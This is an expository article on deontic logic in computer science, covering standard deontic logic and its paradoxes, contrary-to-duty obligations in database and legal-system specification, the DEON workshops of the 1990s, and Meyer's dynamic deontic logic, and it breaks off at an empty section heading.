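# Deontic logic in computer science and normative multi-agent systems

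## What deontic logic is and why computer scientists took it up

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the Greek *déon*, meaning what is binding or proper. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded it as an academic field with a 1951 paper. For more than three decades its users were mostly philosophers and legal theorists, who wanted to know what follows from statements such as "you ought to keep your promise" or "smoking is forbidden here". In the late 1980s computer scientists began using it to describe systems whose rules can be broken.

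Two of them, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, gave the reason in the preface to a 1993 collection that grew out of the First International Workshop on Deontic Logic in Computer Science. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, quote the passage. A specification is a statement of how a system must behave, and "often illegal behavior is just ruled out by specification", Meyer and Wieringa wrote. For some systems that is no use, because the illegal behaviour is going to happen anyway and the designer has to say what comes next. A library system whose specification admits only punctual borrowers has no place for a fine. Meyer and Wieringa used the name "normative system" for any system that one can describe or specify only with the help of normative concepts. (Elsewhere the phrase commonly means just a set of norms, a norm being a rule that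 binds the members of a group or system and that they can break.)

*The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* (Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, 1996) applies the idea to databases by distinguishing hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints are statements that cannot be false, such as that every employee is a person or that nobody's age goes down, so the system should refuse data that contradict them. Soft constraints describe only how things should be. For example, a salary should never fall, a borrowed book should come back within three weeks, and a bank account should not have a negative balance. If a bank's computer refused to store a negative balance, its record of the account would be false, so it has to store the balance and mark it as a violation. In the paper's library example, borrowing a book creates an obligation to return it within three weeks.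 Failure to return it makes a special proposition true, which stands for "violation" and triggers an obligation to pay two dollars.

### Standard deontic logic

The formal language adds one symbol to ordinary propositional logic. Oφ means "it is obligatory that φ", where φ is any statement. Prohibition and permission then need no symbols of their own:

- Fφ, "φ is forbidden", is short for O¬φ: it is obligatory that not φ.
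- Pφ, "φ is permitted", is short for ¬O¬φ: it is not obligatory that not φ.

Von Wright took this pattern from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where "possible" means "not necessarily not". The analogy breaks at one point. Whatever is necessary is true, but plenty of obligatory things never happen. McNamara and Prakken, in the *Introduction* to their 1999 volume *Norms, Logics and Information Systems*, describe how logicians replaced the principle "what is necessary is true" with the weaker "what is obligatory is permitted". The result was standard deontic logic, or SDL, which has two axioms and a rule of its own:

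- **K:** O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If it ought to be that φ implies ψ, and φ ought to be, then ψ ought to be.
- **D:** ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if φ is a theorem, then Oφ is a theorem too.

Necessitation looks odd because it makes every tautology obligatory, and von Wright left it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it largely as a convenience that puts SDL into a well-studied family of modal logics. But if φ → ψ is a theorem, necessitation gives O(φ → ψ), and K then gives Oφ → Oψ. Every logical consequence of an obligation is therefore obligatory, which causes many of SDL's difficulties.

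The semantics uses possible worlds, which for a software designer can be the possible states of a system. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, worlds in which nobody breaks the obligations that hold in the original one. Oφ is true in a world if φ is true in all its ideal alternatives, and Pφ is true if φ is true in at least one of them. The relation between worlds and their ideal alternatives must be serial, meaning that every world has at least one ideal alternative. Seriality makes D valid. If Oφ and O¬φ both held in some world, φ and ¬φ would both have to be true in each of its ideal alternatives. That is impossible, so the world would have no ideal alternatives, which seriality rules out.

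The semantics does not require a world to be one of its own ideal alternatives. A book can be overdue in one world but returned in all of that world's ideal alternatives. In the first world, "the borrower ought to return the book" and "the borrower has not returned the book" are then both true without contradiction, which is the minimum required for a soft constraint.

SDL has no symbol for a norm. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, stress that it represents only the obligations and permissions that follow from norms in a given situation. Later logics represent the norms themselves. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because the field no longer treats SDL as a standard. Researchers still compare other systems against it.

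### Chisholm's paradox with an error and a warning

SDL can record that something has gone wrong. It runs into trouble one step later, over what ought to happen then. An obligation that comes into force when someone or something has violated another obligation is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the two-dollar fine is one. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a four-sentence story about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours and does not go, which SDL cannot represent properly. Meyer and colleagues restate it for software:

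1. No error ought to occur.
2. If an error occurs, the system ought to give a warning.
3. If no error occurs, the system ought not to give a warning.
4. An error has occurred.

Any engineer might write these sentences, which are plainly consistent, and none follows from the others. Let e stand for "an error has occurred" and w for "the system gives a warning". But the most literal translation of the sentences into SDL leads to a contradiction in four steps.

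| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬e | no error |
| 2 | e → Ow | the warning rule |
| 3 | O(¬e → ¬w) | the rule against false alarms |
| 4 | e | the fact |
| 5 | O¬e → O¬w | line 3 and axiom K |
| 6 | O¬w | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | Ow | lines 2 and 4 |
| 8 | Ow ∧ O¬w | lines 6 and 7, against axiom D |

The translation puts the O in different places in the two conditional rules, and writing them alike doesn't solve the problem, because it makes one of them redundant. If the rule against false alarms becomes ¬e → O¬w, it follows from line 4 alone. By line 4 there is an error, so ¬e is false, and in propositional logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The absurd ¬e → Ow follows in the same way. If the warning rule instead becomes O(e → w), it follows from line 1. By line 1 no ideal state contains an error, so "if there is an error, there is a warning" holds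 in every ideal state whatever the designer wants. O(e → ¬w) follows just as well. It is worse for the engineer that O(e → w) and e together no longer yield Ow, so the actual error creates no obligation to warn anybody.

Giving up axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that K and necessitation still allow Oψ to be derived from Ow and O¬w, for every ψ. A single logged error would oblige the system both to erase its disk and not to erase it. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named a less obvious problem the pragmatic oddity. O¬e and Ow together give O(¬e ∧ w), so in every ideal state there is a warning about an error that has not occurred.

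Meyer and colleagues' own solution uses several obligation operators, each with its own frame of reference, and applies D only within a frame. With □ meaning "in every possible state", their formulas would be O₁¬e, □(¬e → O₂¬w), □(e → O₃w) and e. The two conditional rules now have the same form, and the set is consistent. It implies O₃w, an obligation to warn, and O₁O₂¬w, which says that ideally there would be an obligation not to warn. Pigozzi and van der Torre raise two doubts about numbered operators in general. Extended examples seem to need more and more of them (if there is an error and no warning, there should be a log entry; if there is no log entry either, another duty applies, and so on). It is also not always clear which rules are primary. If the list did not include "no error ought to occur", the warning rule would look like an ordinary first-order duty.

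### Conditional obligation and the two kinds of detachment

A different repair adds a second argument to the obligation operator, for the condition. O(q|p) means "it ought to be that q, given p". Von Wright introduced this dyadic operator in 1956, and Bengt Hansson and David Lewis later supplied the semantics that most people now associate with it. Their semantics ranks worlds instead of dividing them into ideal ones and the rest. O(q|p) is true when q holds in the best worlds where p holds. Plain Oq means that q holds in the best worlds of all.

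For the error and the warning there are four kinds of state, and Pigozzi and van der Torre's ranking for Chisholm's example carries over directly, from best to worst:

1. no error and no warning
2. no error, but a warning
3. an error and a warning
4. an error and no warning

The best state overall has no error, so O¬e is true. Among the error-free states, the best has no warning, so O(¬w|¬e) is true. Among the states with an error, the best has a warning, so O(w|e) is true. All three rules hold together, none is redundant, and the actual error doesn't contradict them. The ranking can also represent an error with a warning as bad and a silent error as worse, which SDL cannot do. The familiar inference from "there should be no warning" to "given an error, there should be no warning" fails, as it should, because adding a condition can change which states are best.

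The difficulty arises when we ask what ought to be done now that the error is on the screen. Logicians call deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one "detachment", and there are two ways to do it.

- **Factual detachment** uses what is the case: from O(w|e) and e, infer Ow.
- **Deontic detachment** uses what ought to be the case: from O(¬w|¬e) and O¬e, infer O¬w.

Factual and deontic detachment both look reasonable, and people use both. But accepting both brings back Ow ∧ O¬w, the conflict of line 8, so a logic that keeps axiom D cannot have the two in full. The ranking semantics validates deontic detachment and gives up factual detachment. Ow would require the best of all four states to contain a warning, and it does not, however many errors occur. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that the approach represents Chisholm's three rules but barely deals with the fact. That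 may be tolerable for a philosopher, but a fault-tolerant controller has to act on the fact.

McNamara and Prakken list several compromises. One makes detachment depend on time: deontic detachment holds until it is settled that someone has violated or will violate the primary obligation, and factual detachment applies from then on. This works for a late library book but not for Prakken and Sergot's holiday-cottage version, which does not involve the passage of time. Its rules forbid dogs, require a sign at any cottage that has a dog anyway, and forbid the sign at a cottage without a dog, and there is a dog. Another compromise, from Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, separates ideal obligations, which come from deontic detachment, from actual ones, which come from factual detachment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes a later version by José Carmo and Jones on the grounds that "ought"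 does not seem to be ambiguous in this way and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is meant to guide action. The objection has less force in software, where a designer can stipulate that one operator is used to record violations and the other to select the next action. A third approach treats deontic detachment as a default that holds unless there is evidence of a violation.

### Which paradoxes matter to an engineer

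Chisholm's puzzle is one of many paradoxes in SDL. In Ross's paradox, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it". In the paradox of the gentle murderer, Smith ought not to kill, ought to kill gently if he kills, and does kill. Since killing gently implies killing, it follows in SDL that he ought to kill. Meyer and Dignum (1994) asked in the subtitle of *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic Revisited* whether computer scientists should be bothered by the concerns of philosophers.

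Meyer and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of obligation that SDL blurs. Ought-to-be obligations concern states of affairs (the balance ought not to be negative), while ought-to-do obligations concern actions (the customer ought to deposit money). They hold that the two need different logics. For ought-to-be, they keep a version of SDL. For ought-to-do, they use a logic built for reasoning about programs and define a forbidden action as one that leads to a violation.

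A specification usually needs both ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints. In *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints*, d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa show that one system can hold both without reducing either to the other. Meyer and colleagues use an example from overseas trade to show how a rule about states can imply a rule about actions. A seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, the document that proves ownership. The rule about states is that if the carrier has the goods, the seller ought to have the bill. Handing over the goods results in the carrier having them, and a seller without a bill still has none if the carrier does not send it. It follows that a seller who has no bill must not hand over the goods without the carrier sending one.

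They claim that once ought-to-be is separated from ought-to-do, every deontic paradox in the literature is harmless in specification except the contrary-to-duty ones, such as the gentle murderer. They argue that Oφ need only mean "ideally, φ" here, which makes Ross's paradox trivially true. If the letter is in the post in every ideal state, then in every ideal state it is in the post or on the fire. Nobody who reads the formula this way will think that burning the letter discharges the duty, since the obligation to mail it still stands.

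This is convincing for Ross's paradox but less so for some of the others. Axiom D is on Meyer and colleagues' list of paradoxes, and they concede that norms conflict in practice. A system that takes its rules from two authorities may well meet a conflict, and Broersen and colleagues consider logics that exclude conflicts unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning. SDL also has a problem with permission. It makes "you may read or delete the file" true if only reading is allowed, but most people would take the sentence to mean that they can choose either. The same three researchers published more than one formal repair of that puzzle.

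The exception they make for contrary-to-duty rules is better supported, because such rules are common. Jones found Chisholm's pattern in ordinary library regulations: the borrower shall return the document by the due date; if the borrower does not, the library shall take disciplinary action; if the borrower does, it shall not. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the trade procedure. Broersen and colleagues extend the point to software agents, programs that choose their own actions and so must be able to take account of a norm both when they follow it and when they break it.

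## From legal expert systems and system specification to the first DEON workshops

Two groups of researchers encountered rules of this kind in the 1980s. One group, working in what is now called legal informatics, wrote programs that applied the law, and the other specified databases and other software. The best-known of the legal programs made almost no use of a logic of obligation, though such a logic might seem well suited to them.

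### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, with no expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. Each rule has a single conclusion and a list of conditions, a form that the programming language Prolog can execute. Slightly shortened, the rule for the Act's first subsection is:

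- x acquires British citizenship on date y under section 1(1) if
  - x was born in the UK on y,
  - y is no earlier than the day the Act came into force, and
  - on y, a parent of x was a British citizen or was settled in the UK.

The program works backwards from a question. To determine whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen in January 1984, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and turns the rule's conditions into smaller questions about where Peter was born, who his father is, and whether his father was a citizen on the day of Peter's birth. It prompts the user for any information it cannot derive, and on request it lists the rules it used to reach its answer.

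The rule contains no obligation, so nobody can violate section 1(1). The Act mostly defines a status, which a person either has or lacks. One clause does grant a permission, allowing the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read "twelve months" as "six years", but even this clause could be written without a permission operator. Sergot and colleagues wrote two rules for it, one for the ordinary case and one that applies only if the Secretary has decided to use the discretion. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen, but not whether the Secretary used the discretion lawfully, because the second rule takes the decision as given. The pages that Sadri left untranslated dealt largely with amendments to other Acts, discretionary decisions and offences, so the program did not cover the part of the Act about wrongdoing.

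Negation gave the group trouble. An abandoned newborn counts as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the program has to draw a conclusion from missing information and withdraw it if the parents turn up, although the Act has no provision for withdrawing it. Conditions about what a person's status would have been "but for his having died" were also tedious and needed whole sets of extra rules.

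By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues put the complete Act at about 500 rules, which they had not moved to a larger machine by the time they published. They had never intended to build a fully functional system. Bench-Capon and Coenen later wrote that the Imperial College work was mainly meant to demonstrate the power of logic programming. Others took up the method, mostly in Europe. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, mentions Esplex, a project in Florence.

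### Does a legal program need deontic logic?

In the 1970s, Thorne McCarty, an American pioneer of legal reasoning by computer, built TAXMAN, a program that applied rules of corporate tax law. Its limitations persuaded him that a legal program needs both a conceptual model of the area of life that the law regulates and a logic of permission and obligation. He published such a logic in 1983. In a 1987 book on legal expert systems, Richard Susskind argued that because statutes are full of "must", "may" and "shall", the need for a deontic logic in a legal inference engine "would seem beyond dispute".

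The Imperial College group disputed it. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, described the dispute and cited two programs that already satisfied their users. One helped clerks at the UK Department of Social Security forecast retirement pensions. It had a caseload of more than 300,000 a year and recovered its development cost in less than a year. The other, which Susskind co-developed with one other person, guided lawyers through the law of latent damage, a difficult area close to negligence. Both ran on commercial software that offered nothing beyond propositional logic.

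Bench-Capon explained that the need for normative reasoning depends on who is using the program. Researchers interested in hard cases and those interested in welfare offices had each described their own users correctly. A clerk who decides routine claims has no authority to depart from the law, so for the clerk's purposes, whatever the law says ought to be the case can be treated as being the case. A senior judge faced with conflicting principles must choose which to follow, and the decision may become a new norm. A program to support that judge would need normative reasoning as well as McCarty's conceptual model.

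In the same 1989 conference proceedings Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, showed how far one could get with prohibitions. Robert Kowalski, also of the Imperial group, took the section of the Nationality Act on loss of citizenship. Let A stand for "the Secretary of State may deprive this person of citizenship". Two subsections give conditions B under which A holds. A third forbids deprivation unless C, where C means that the Secretary is satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. Kowalski read the prohibition as an integrity constraint, a statement that every state of a database must satisfy:

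- not (A and not C)

One can then remove the constraint by building it into the rules. Each rule "A if B" becomes "A if B and C", which makes the prohibition another condition on the permission. The program then gives the right answer about what the Secretary may do. But if the Secretary signs the order when C is not met, the constraint version becomes inconsistent, while the rewritten version has no prohibition for the order to violate. Kowalski left open for further research whether positive obligations could also be treated as integrity constraints.

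Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a different test in *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992). Sergot had led the Nationality Act work, and Bench-Capon cites him for the view that legal programs can do without deontic logic. Jones and Sergot blamed much of the disagreement on a "misplaced preoccupation with the surface formulation of legislative texts". The word "shall" in a statute does not determine whether deontic logic is needed. They argued that deontic logic has to be taken seriously whenever it is necessary to make explicit, and reason about, the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. Their main illustration was the library regulations at Imperial College.

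Their test accounts for the Nationality Act program, which had no violations to reason about. It also divides cases differently from Bench-Capon's. Fining a late borrower is routine and doesn't require a librarian to weigh principles, but it consists entirely of comparing what borrowers did with what they should have done.

### The library book

People who specified databases had reached the library by their own route. Wieringa, Meyer and Weigand (1989), in *Specifying dynamic and deontic integrity constraints*, had already brought deontic logic to database design, building on a logic of actions and violations that Meyer published in 1988. Meyer and colleagues write the two library rules as follows:

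- [borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b) ≤ 3 weeks)
- V<sub>return(p, b)</sub> → O(pay(p, $2, b))

The square brackets come from the logic of programs, where [α]φ means that φ holds after action α. So the first line means that after person p borrows book b, p ought to return it within three weeks. V<sub>return(p, b)</sub> is the violation proposition, and the second line attaches the fine to it.

Suppose Ann borrows a book on 1 March and ought to return it by 22 March, but doesn't. On 23 March the system can record that Ann still has the book and has violated her obligation, and derive that she ought to pay $2. The designer can handle non-payment in the same way, using a second violation proposition, for example to suspend her card.

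If the first line were instead a hard constraint that no book is on loan for more than three weeks, the system could not enforce it by refusing bad data, because the arrival of 23 March would break it. The system could either keep the loan on file, so that its data contradict its specification, or delete the loan and have a false record of where the book is.

The fine also loses its effect. The condition in "If a loan is overdue, the borrower ought to pay $2" is now false in every state the specification allows, so the rule is trivially true, as in the failed translations of Chisholm's story. A fine of $2,000 would fit the specification equally well, and nobody would ever owe either amount. Leaving out the constraint would keep the records accurate, but then the system could not distinguish Ann's loan on 23 March from one that is in order.

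A single rule doesn't need a new logic. A programmer can add a field called "overdue" and a rule that charges $2 when it is set, and V is more or less that field. The operator O also records what has been violated, which matters when there are several rules and some apply only because others have been violated.

The two formulas also do not settle whether Ann, once she has paid, still has to bring the book back. Any real library would want both the fine and the book. Brown and Carmo (1996), in *Third international workshop on deontic logic in computer science*, make the general point that when a violation brings a new obligation into force, the old one should not vanish, because the system has to recognise that it existed and that someone violated it. A violation differs in this respect from an exception. If the librarian had given Ann an extra week, the three-week limit would not have applied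 to her and there would be no violation to fine.

*Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* (Wieringa and Meyer, 1991) gives another version of the example, in which a borrower's violation, a late return, obliges the library to send a reminder. The operator O alone does not specify who has an obligation, so Wieringa and Meyer added actors to the logic. Actors carry out actions and are responsible for fulfilling obligations.

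### Faults, contracts and governed messages

Deontic logic also had applications outside databases. McNamara and Prakken trace its use for specifying computer systems to 1987 work by Khosla and Tom Maibaum, who also considered fault-tolerant systems. Designers of such systems accept that they cannot rule out every failure, so the specification has to state what the system should do after one. Electronic contracts similarly include clauses for what happens if the goods are late or the buyer does not pay. Ronald Lee of the University of Texas at Austin worked on such contracts and, with Young Ryu, wrote a logic-programming model of deontic reasoning in which later information can defeat earlier conclusions.

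Naftaly Minsky of Rutgers University took a stricter approach. In his law-governed systems, the components of a distributed program exchange messages under an explicit law, which the system enforces by blocking forbidden messages. This makes many violations impossible instead of recording them, a method that designers of agent societies later called regimentation. Like the legal programmers, Minsky kept the law as a separate, readable set of rules. He served on the programme committee of the first DEON workshop.

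### Amsterdam to Bologna

The workshops took their name, DEON, from the field. Four of them took place before the end of the 1990s.

| Workshop | Organisers or editors | Contributed papers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, December 1991 | Roel Wieringa, John-Jules Meyer, Arend Soeteman | 20 | Carlos Alchourrón, Risto Hilpinen, Tom Maibaum |
| Oslo, January 1994 | Andrew Jones, Henning Herrestad, Christen Krogh | 14 | Alchourrón, David Makinson, Meyer, Lennart Åqvist |
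| Sesimbra, January 1996 | Mark Brown, José Carmo | 12 | Nuel Belnap, Jones, Krister Segerberg, Marek Sergot |
| Bologna, January 1998 | Paul McNamara, Henry Prakken, Giovanni Sartor, Alberto Artosi | 19 | Georg Henrik von Wright, Claudio Pizzi, Makinson, Donald Nute |

DEON mixed disciplines from the start. Meyer and Wieringa were computer scientists and Soeteman a philosopher of law, all at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. According to DEON's 1991 record, their programme committee included the philosophers Åqvist and Hilpinen and the legal theorist Jaap Hage, as well as Minsky, Lee and a researcher from Hewlett-Packard in Bristol. Nine of the 20 papers name an application in their titles, such as legal expert systems, contracts, computer security policies, fault-tolerant programs or database integrity. One author, Moffett, cautiously phrased the title as a question, "Distributed system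 management policies: an application for deontic logic?"

Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 volume, *Deontic Logic in Computer Science: Normative System Specification*, grew out of this meeting. Its preface describes deontic logic as a philosophers' tool that now has "a more profane application", and lists office systems, fault tolerance, security policies and natural-language processing alongside the obvious case of legal expert systems. The editors wanted to treat all of these as normative systems. They wrote two opening surveys, one of deontic logic and one of its applications, so that readers who knew only one of these subjects could start with the other. Alchourrón and Hilpinen wrote the philosophical chapters, and the remaining chapters covered specification, confidentiality, legal language, contracts and communication.

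Jones and Sergot wrote the last chapter, which developed their 1992 article. They argued that, at the right level of abstraction, law and computer systems are both normative systems in Meyer and Wieringa's sense. In 1995, the research centre for computers and law at the University of Oslo's law faculty included the chapter in its anniversary volume as *On the characterization of law and computer systems*.

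*Review of deontic logic in computer science* offers a small piece of evidence that the 1993 book helped researchers from different fields talk to each other. The reviewer, an AI researcher, reports being surprised to find common ground with a visiting specialist in distributed systems by discussing the book's contents. Both were computer scientists, though, and the conversation did not include a lawyer. The reviewer expected the book to interest people in AI, especially AI and law, and people in formal system specification.

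Sergot and McCarty, who had been on opposite sides of the 1980s dispute, both served on the committee for the Oslo workshop, Sergot as co-chair. The main question there was how conditional obligations relate to default reasoning, which uses rules that hold unless an exception applies. Lawyers face this problem with statutes and their exceptions, and philosophers face it with promises that an emergency overrides. The proceedings of the 1994 workshop came out in a series on computers and law. In 1996 the logic journal *Studia Logica* published a selection that kept the papers on prima facie duties and contrary-to-duty obligations, along with one on databases, but left out those on bureaucratic rules, legal rules, civil procedure and roles in organisations. This was a natural choice for a logic journal, but as a result the practical half of the meeting reached fewer logicians.

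Brown, a philosopher, and Carmo, a mathematician, reported on the third workshop, in the Portuguese town of Sesimbra. They had accepted only 12 papers to leave time for discussion. The invited speakers gave three incompatible diagnoses of the contrary-to-duty paradoxes. Segerberg added actions to the logic, Belnap added time, and Jones held that neither is essential to the problem. The closing discussion compared two ways of representing action. Computer scientists named the actions and described their results, as in the library formula. Philosophers left actions unnamed and wrote that an agent brings about some state of affairs. According to Brown and Carmo, this style of logic was almost unknown outside philosophy. The workshops existed mainly to show computer scientists the use of deontic logic, but Brown and Carmo noticed that philosophers were also picking up dynamic logic and an interest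 in automated reasoning.

This is better evidence of shared problems than the committee lists, because people from different departments were arguing about versions of Chisholm's four sentences. It is harder to tell how much the lawyers shared these problems. Legal theorists took part throughout, and the fourth workshop met in the law faculty at Bologna, where von Wright gave the opening lecture. But the legal participants came mainly from universities, and the clerks and solicitors Bench-Capon had in mind did not need what the workshops were discussing.

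By then the balance had also shifted towards theory. In DEON's 1998 programme, the four talks closest to applications, out of 19, filled one afternoon. Sergot spoke on automating the analysis of regulations, and the other three talks covered fraud, breaches of security protocols and the design of organisations.

### What ran and what stayed on paper

The working legal programs, such as the Nationality Act fragment and the pension forecaster, did not use deontic logic. Most of the work that did use it consisted of formulas and small examples, including the library example. In 1996 Brown and Carmo wrote of applications that were "potential or actual". Three years later McNamara and Prakken found very few uses of deontic logic to represent legal knowledge, and called the existing ones, especially McCarty's, "still largely theoretical".

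They offered two possible reasons. First, many legal concepts are either pure definitions, such as "vehicle" and "nationality", or only indirectly about duties, such as "negligent". Second, deontic logic had rarely been implemented on computers, so people who needed a working program used tools that had been. The first reason fits the Nationality Act well. The second seems to matter more for a library or a contract, where the duties were clear enough but the software was missing.

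There were exceptions. At Oslo, Ong and Lee described a program that detects deontic dilemmas in bureaucratic rules. Sergot wrote a program based on the theory of normative positions, which lists every combination of duties and permissions that one or more people can have towards an act. For instance, a regulation that lets a doctor read a file may leave open whether she is also free not to read it, and whether anyone else may stop her. The program works through such alternatives in increasing detail, and Sergot hoped it would help people draft unambiguous rules, for example on access to a database.

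## Dynamic deontic logic: obligations attached to actions

The violation proposition V in the library rules goes back to the American logician Alan Ross Anderson. In 1958 Anderson showed how to define obligation with nothing but the logic of necessity and one extra symbol. The symbol originally stood for a sanction, but later authors mostly write V and read it as "there is a violation". With □ for "necessarily", the definition is:

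- Oφ means □(¬φ → V)

It ought to be that φ if, necessarily, a violation occurs whenever φ is false. In an unpublished manuscript of 1950, the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger had defined Oφ in a parallel way, as □(Q → φ), where the constant Q stands for whatever morality prescribes. Anglberger notes in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* that the two definitions coincide if Q means "no sanction".

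Meyer and colleagues show how close this is to SDL. If we call a world ideal when V is false in it, □(¬φ → V) means that φ holds in every ideal world. SDL defines obligation the same way, except that here all worlds share the same ideal alternatives. If at least one world is free of violations, axiom D also holds, and SDL's paradoxes come with it. The practical advantage is that other rules can refer to V, as the rule for the library's fine does.

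### Putting the violation after the action

Anderson's formula does not distinguish ought-to-be from ought-to-do. John-Jules Meyer's 1988 system, PDeL, is a logic of ought-to-do. It uses dynamic logic, the logic of programs behind the square brackets in the library rules, which keeps actions and statements apart. If α is an action and φ a statement, [α]φ says that φ holds after every execution of α, and ⟨α⟩φ says that φ holds after at least one. Looking back on the system in 2019, Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, called the idea very simple. It takes three definitions, in which −α stands for not doing α:

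- **Forbidden:** Fα means [α]V. Every execution of α ends in a violation.
- **Permitted:** Pα means ¬Fα, which is the same as ⟨α⟩¬V. At least one execution of α ends without a violation.
- **Obligatory:** Oα means F(−α), which is the same as [−α]V. Every way of not doing α ends in a violation.

Suppose a bill falls due today. V is false in the states "due" and "paid" and true in the state "overdue". Each day the customer does one of three things: pays by card, posts a cheque that might not arrive in time, or reads the newspaper. Once the bill is overdue, the company no longer accepts cheques.

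| State | Action | Leads to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| due | pay | paid | permitted |
| due | post | paid or overdue | permitted |
| due | read | overdue | forbidden |
| overdue | pay | paid | permitted and obligatory |
| overdue | post | overdue | forbidden |
| overdue | read | overdue | forbidden |

Posting the cheque is permitted because one of its two outcomes avoids V. Paying by card is not obligatory on the first day, because the customer can post the cheque instead and still end up in "paid". The customer must either pay by card or post the cheque, because the only other option is the newspaper. When the bill is overdue, every action except paying by card leaves V true, so paying by card becomes obligatory. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the logic derives it from the diagram without a special rule.

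If every available action led to V, each of them would be both obligatory and forbidden. PDeL can represent such a dilemma without contradiction because it has no counterpart of axiom D.

### What counts as not paying

The definition of obligation depends on −α, which is much harder to define than ¬φ. If −α is simply the complement of α, leading from a state to every state that α does not lead to, it can include impossible transitions. For the overdue bill, "not paying" would lead to "overdue" and also to "due", although no action can return to an earlier day. Since V is false in "due", [−pay]V fails, and paying is no longer obligatory.

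Meyer rejected the complement for other reasons. One was that not doing an action should leave room for a different action with the same effect. A cheque that arrives in time settles the bill just as a card payment does, and posting it is still a way of not paying by card. Meyer therefore took the complement over names of actions instead of over their results, and concedes that this may be controversial. The other reason concerns sequences. Write α;β for doing α and then β, α + β for a choice between them, and α & β for doing both at once. There are two ways of failing to do α;β, since one can fail at the start or do α and then fail to do β:

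- −(α;β) = −α + (α;−β)

The semantics that gives this result uses steps and traces. A step is a non-empty set of simple actions performed together, and a trace is an infinite sequence of steps. If we leave the cheque aside and suppose the customer can pay and read on the same day, the possible steps are {pay}, {read} and {pay, read}. The action "pay" denotes all traces whose first step contains pay, whatever comes later. Its negation, −pay, denotes all traces whose first step does not contain pay, so that step must be {read}. A choice α + β denotes the union of the two actions' sets of traces, and the parallel action α & β denotes their intersection. Negation then behaves as it does in propositional logic, so −(α + β) is −α & −β, and −(α & β) is −α + −β.

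If one step can include several actions, reading the newspaper becomes permitted, because "read" now covers reading while paying, which leads to "paid". Reading without paying (read & −pay) is forbidden, which seems right.

Infinite traces have no end at which to check V, so Meyer checks it after the significant part of a trace, the shortest opening stretch after which anything may follow. This part is one step long for "pay" and two for "pay, then read". With this definition, the familiar law of dynamic logic that [α + β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ and [β]φ together no longer holds. For example, every trace belongs to a + −a (doing a or not doing it), so the significant part is empty and [a + −a]φ means only that φ is true now. But time passes whether or not anyone does a. If φ is "It is one minute past noon", it can be true after a and true after −a without being true at noon.

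Anglberger showed that without this device, every action is forbidden after a forbidden one. In the algebra of actions, a is the same as a + (a;b), because anyone who does a and then b has done a. If equal actions can replace each other in formulas, Fa implies F(a;b), and therefore [a]Fb, for any action b. A customer who read the newspaper on the due date instead of paying would be forbidden to pay the next day. Anglberger also proved that adding the principle "what is obligatory is permitted" leaves no possible action forbidden.

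Meyer replies that PDeL never allowed the substitution, because it checks for a violation after one step for a and after two for a;b. Whether V is still true after the second step depends on b. This blocks the proof, but it leaves a logic that Meyer describes as "less elegant and familiar" than standard dynamic logic. The point is easy to miss because the axioms printed in Meyer and colleagues' paper on information systems include the law for choice without the restriction it needs. Later work often avoided the difficulty by allowing negation only on single named actions.

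### Rules for combined actions

With some conditions on significant parts, the definitions yield these laws:

| | Sequence α;β | Choice α + β | Parallel α & β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | equivalent to [α]Fβ | equivalent to Fα and Fβ together | follows from Fα, and from Fβ |
| Obligatory | equivalent to Oα and [α]Oβ together | follows from Oα, and from Oβ | equivalent to Oα and Oβ together |
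| Permitted | equivalent to ⟨α⟩Pβ | equivalent to "Pα or Pβ" | implies both Pα and Pβ |

The row for obligation follows from the row for prohibition and the treatment of −α. For example, O(α & β) means that −(α & β), which is the choice −α + −β, is forbidden. A choice is forbidden only if both options are, so α and β are each obligatory. A sequence can fail because the first action is not done, or because the first is done and the second does not follow. Both failures are forbidden, so a customer who ought to pay and then file the receipt ought to pay, and after paying ought to file the receipt.

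In 1993 Meyer expected the move to dynamic logic to remove "most (if not all) of the nasty paradoxes", but the results have been mixed. Dynamic deontic logic drops SDL's ban on conflicting obligations, and some paradoxes cannot be stated in it because O applies to actions rather than arbitrary sentences. But Ross's paradox survives as Oα → O(α + β). So does the penitent's paradox, in which forbidding a crime also forbids committing it while doing penance for it.

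### Chisholm's story before, during and after

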